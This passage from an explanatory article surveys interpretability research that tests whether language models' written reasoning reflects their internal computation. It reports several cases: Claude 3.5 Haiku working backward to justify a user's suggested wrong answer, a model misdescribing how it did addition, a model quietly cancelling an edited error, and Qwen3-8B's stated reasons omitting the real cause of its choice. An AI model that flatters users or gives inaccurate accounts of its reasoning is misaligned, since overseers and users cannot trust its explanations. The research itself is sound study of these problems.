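$$\text{distance}(u,v) = w_2 \cdot |z_u - z_v|$$

$$\text{adjacency}(u,v) = \sigma\big(w_3 \cdot |z_u - z_v|\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training sets the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ so that the predictions match known proofs and leaves the model unchanged.

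A program then rebuilds the graph. It takes the statement with the greatest predicted depth as the conclusion, and draws one arrow from each remaining statement to the deeper statement that the adjacency probe rates most likely to be adjacent to it. It then adds arrows between other pairs that the probes rate as close enough and likely enough to be adjacent.

With Qwen3-14B, this worked best in the middle layers. In one example, the program recovered five of the six correct arrows at layer 22 and drew few false ones. At layer 8, it recovered at most four and drew many false ones. The probes did much worse without the facts and rules, and worse still when simple word features replaced the activations. When the researchers shuffled the correct labels before training, performance fell to almost nothing. The activations therefore contain information about the proof that the wording of a single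 statement doesn't supply.

Much of the reconstructed graph could come from the depth of the statements alone. In the test proofs, arrows join 90% of the pairs one level apart and about 10% of the pairs two to five levels apart. Someone who knew only each statement's depth could join all pairs one level apart and get 90% precision and 82% recall, an F1 of 0.86. A good reconstruction is therefore stronger evidence that activations represent the order of the proof than that they represent which premises support which conclusion. Each arrow also joins only two statements, so the graph can't show whether two premises support a conclusion jointly or separately.

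A bigger limitation is that the target is the problem's known proof, which shows what logically supports the answer. Nobody has an independent record of the model's own reasons to compare with this proof. For a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-5 Mini created the target graphs from worked answers supplied with the problems, so these targets are even further removed from the reasoning of the model being tested.

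As Qwen3-14B wrote its reasoning, the rebuilt graph came to resemble the proof more closely in runs that ended in a correct answer, but changed little in runs that ended in a wrong one. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign of clearer internal organization in the successful runs. But a failed run could contain an equally definite argument for the wrong answer and still score badly, because the graph is compared with the correct proof.

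A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. To test whether Qwen3-4B used what the probes detected, Zhong and colleagues took 121 problems that it had answered incorrectly and stopped each trace after 384 tokens. Where the trace mentioned statements from the proof, they slightly changed the activations in the direction that brought the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. They then had the model continue each trace three times.

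| Changes to the activations | Correct continuations, originally wrong | Correct continuations, originally right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 363 (12.9%) | 332 of 363 (91.5%) |
| One, after 384 tokens | 63 of 363 (17.4%) | 331 of 363 (91.2%) |
| Three, up to 2,048 tokens | 73 of 363 (20.1%) | 334 of 363 (92.0%) |

The changes to the activations helped, but they came from the correct proof, so they may have given the model information it didn't have. They were also compared only with leaving the activations unchanged. A more revealing test would be to push the activations toward a proof of a different conclusion and check whether the model reached that conclusion.

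### Tracing a calculation

Attribution graphs trace the internal steps that contributed to one particular output, so they don't need a known proof. *Circuit Tracing* describes how to build them. Single units in a neural network often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a replacement model whose units, called features, more often stand for one recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they draw an arrow wherever one active feature raises or lowers another's activation, remove the weak arrows, and group similar features by hand.

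*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and the model answered Sacramento. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

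In another case, the model added 36 and 59. The graph shows two routes to the answer. One uses approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers asked the model for the answer in one word, then asked how it got it. The model described the method taught in school, saying "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same two routes. The model's account is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph contains no carrying step and the account leaves out the estimate. Both methods are sound, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the difference. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain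 addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process. However, the model gave its account after the answer, so this case is weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes before answering.

In the other case, the model did write out its working. It had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do reliably without a calculator. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The correct cosine is about 0.76, with the angle in radians. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the knowledge that the next step will multiply by 5. The model divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer.

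The stated network has 0.8 as a premise for 4, but in the attribution graph the arrow runs from 4 to 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8, which supports the direction in the attribution graph.

When the user suggested a different answer, the model's written working consistently changed to end at that answer. When the model instead had to find the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. An observer could make these comparisons from outputs alone and would have good reason to suspect that the model was reasoning backward from the suggested answer. The graph adds evidence about how the suggestion produced the 0.8 in a single run.

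Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model only approximates the original. The method also doesn't trace why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another, so it can't explain why the model used the user's answer. The researchers chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which makes the job much easier than auditing an unfamiliar answer.

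### When an edit changes the mechanism

Changing a number in a trace is one of the best tests from outputs alone, but a model may process an altered trace differently from one it wrote itself. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found this in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had the model add three-digit numbers and put its working into a standard form that adds the second number one digit at a time. For 111 + 435, the working adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546, and then repeats 546 as the sum.

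They then changed one digit in a step, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. On average, across five kinds of step and 256 problems, the model wrote the result implied by the altered digit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original otherwise.

In the other half of cases, the model could still have calculated its answer from the question and the earlier steps. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that it had already reached its answer independently of the trace therefore doesn't follow.

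When they let the model continue freely after an edit, it usually corrected the error:

| What the model did after the edit | Human labels, 60 runs | Language model judge, 3,072 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error openly | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to its answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the correct answer without dealing with the error | 13.3% | 6.0% |

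In one run, the model added a step that is hard to explain as ordinary calculation. The problem was 252 + 175, and the edit had changed the first step to 252 + 500. The model continued with "− 325", which brings the total back to the correct 427. Choosing to subtract 325 requires already having the answer or working it out some other way. Cases where the model openly corrects the error are more ambiguous. The model may have checked the sum, or the sum may have conflicted with an answer it had already reached.

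In the most important experiment, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention to earlier tokens in unedited runs on 20 other problems, then imposed those attention patterns on the model as it processed the edited traces. At the second addition step, the model wrote the result implied by the altered digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it computed its attention normally. With patterns from other edited runs, the rate was 14.7%, so the increase didn't come from fixing the attention patterns alone.

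The model apparently detects the inconsistency and relies less on the altered number. In an unedited trace, it probably relies on that step much more than the text edit suggests. Likewise, if an observer changes 16 students to 12 in the dance class problem and the answer stays at 60%, the model may still have used the 16 in its original run. However, the evidence comes mainly from one step in an easy task. Only a few other steps showed a similar pattern, and it was weaker in most of them.

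### Testing concepts instead of steps

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published a test in September 2026 that removes concepts from the activations and leaves the text alone. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They run the model twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its own trace, and record which features are active when it gives its answer. Then they remove the features common to both runs from the run without a trace and measure the effect on the answer $\hat{y}$:

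$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \text{all features}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \text{shared features removed})$$

A large drop means that the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the trace.

Across five models and four sets of questions, the two runs generally had similar active features, but similarity poorly predicted how much the shared features influenced the answer. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% had an above-median $\Delta p$, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

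The shared features mattered as a group. Removing them had a larger effect than removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features, which had almost no effect. Removing the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so strength may explain part of the result. However, removing unshared features of similar total strength also did little. The effect also varied by layer, by as much as 0.3 between neighboring layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

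Wang and colleagues interpret a high $\Delta p$ as a sign of faithfulness, but a model could score well even if its written steps had no effect on its answer. For example, a model that recalls 21 whether or not it writes Euclid's divisions could use the same concepts in both runs, and removing those concepts would lower the probability of 21. The test is better at detecting a trace that involves quite different concepts from the direct answer.

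Wang and colleagues also found that concepts shared in layers with a high $\Delta p$ did not always appear in the trace. In one example, a text describes Chinese folk art in crisis, and the model correctly infers that folk culture needs protection. The shared features include one that responds to exam-style text and Chinese-to-English translation, neither of which the trace mentions. That feature may have helped produce the answer, but the test removed all the shared features together, so it doesn't show how much this one contributed.

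The example also shows why internal evidence is hard to turn into a justification network. "This is exam-style text" could be a claim, but the feature may just help the model choose a suitable style. In the attribution graphs, the feature "the sum is near 92" is easy to read as a claim, while "say a capital" is more like an instruction. People or language models have to supply these labels, usually by looking at passages that activate the feature. They also have to decide which features make up one premise, and whether several premises jointly support a conclusion. Building a network from activations therefore requires a separate extraction step, which introduces its own errors.

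### Checking explanations against experiments

Researchers can test an explanation without knowing the whole mechanism by checking what it predicts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did this on a large scale in August 2026. Their system, CHIVE, has four stages:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
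2. A Claude model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior.
3. A Claude agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behavior occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With inputs 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses the model gave the range as 2 to 9. The mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses when the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, and in about 57% when the names were `upper` and `lower`. The model had usually traced each step of the code correctly before summarizing the range wrongly, so the names seem to have overridden its own working, even though they were not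 a good reason for its conclusion.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the ground truth, rather than the agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong or miss other causes. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They include the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the agent had thought worth trying.

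The method also works on reasoning traces. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the agent moved the show from first place in the list to last, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. The model's stated reasons did not include the show's position, which nobody had planted as a hint.

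### Tools that turn activations into text

The same claims provide a test for tools that read activations. A second language model, the predictor, sees the conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. If a tool reveals why the model behaved as it did, the predictor should do better with it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations it receives.
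- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a token, with a short description of each.

They scored predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

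| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The team also varied how many times a predictor could use each tool and how many tokens it could examine, and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings. None of this helped. They got the same null result for Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning.

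The tools did change individual predictions. For example, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required the chatbot to answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from those that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. Lowering it was correct, because Gemma still recommended MiniLM after the prompt was edited.

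In another case, Gemma chose "xqc", a channel on the streaming site Twitch, because the name appeared as a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known name, and wrongly lowered, from 0.56 to 0.32, its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. They explicitly stated a causal link for only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed Gemma's behavior. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation. A list of active concepts supplies possible nodes for a justification network but not the links between them.

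This null result is convincing for the three tools and this kind of question, but it doesn't show that activations lack the missing links. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change the activations, because such methods come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor must predict. They didn't test interventions like those Lindsey and colleagues used to check their attribution graphs. Some of the effects may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a score is achievable.

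The same kinds of tools have done better on models that researchers trained to hide a secret or an unusual goal. The hidden concept often stands out in these models because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary behavior, the cause is usually a feature of the prompt, such as the name of an input or the order of a list. The activations will represent such features along with everything else in the prompt, whether or not they affected the answer.

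Some researchers recommend these tools for suggesting explanations that other experiments can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published examples of this, described each behavior without its cause to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For all four, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations, but deciding which of several obvious explanations is right is often harder than thinking of them.

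That task is hardest when no edit to the prompt can answer the question. In its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to investigate, for example, whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of the examples in those cards come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. Failure on questions with checkable answers is a good reason for such caution, although those questions may be too different for the result to apply here.

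A model might also know something about its own processing that these tools miss. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. Both improved substantially and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. To test whether self-knowledge explained the improvement, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on data about itself and on data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after the same training. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning how a model tends to behave, which an outside observer can learn equally well.
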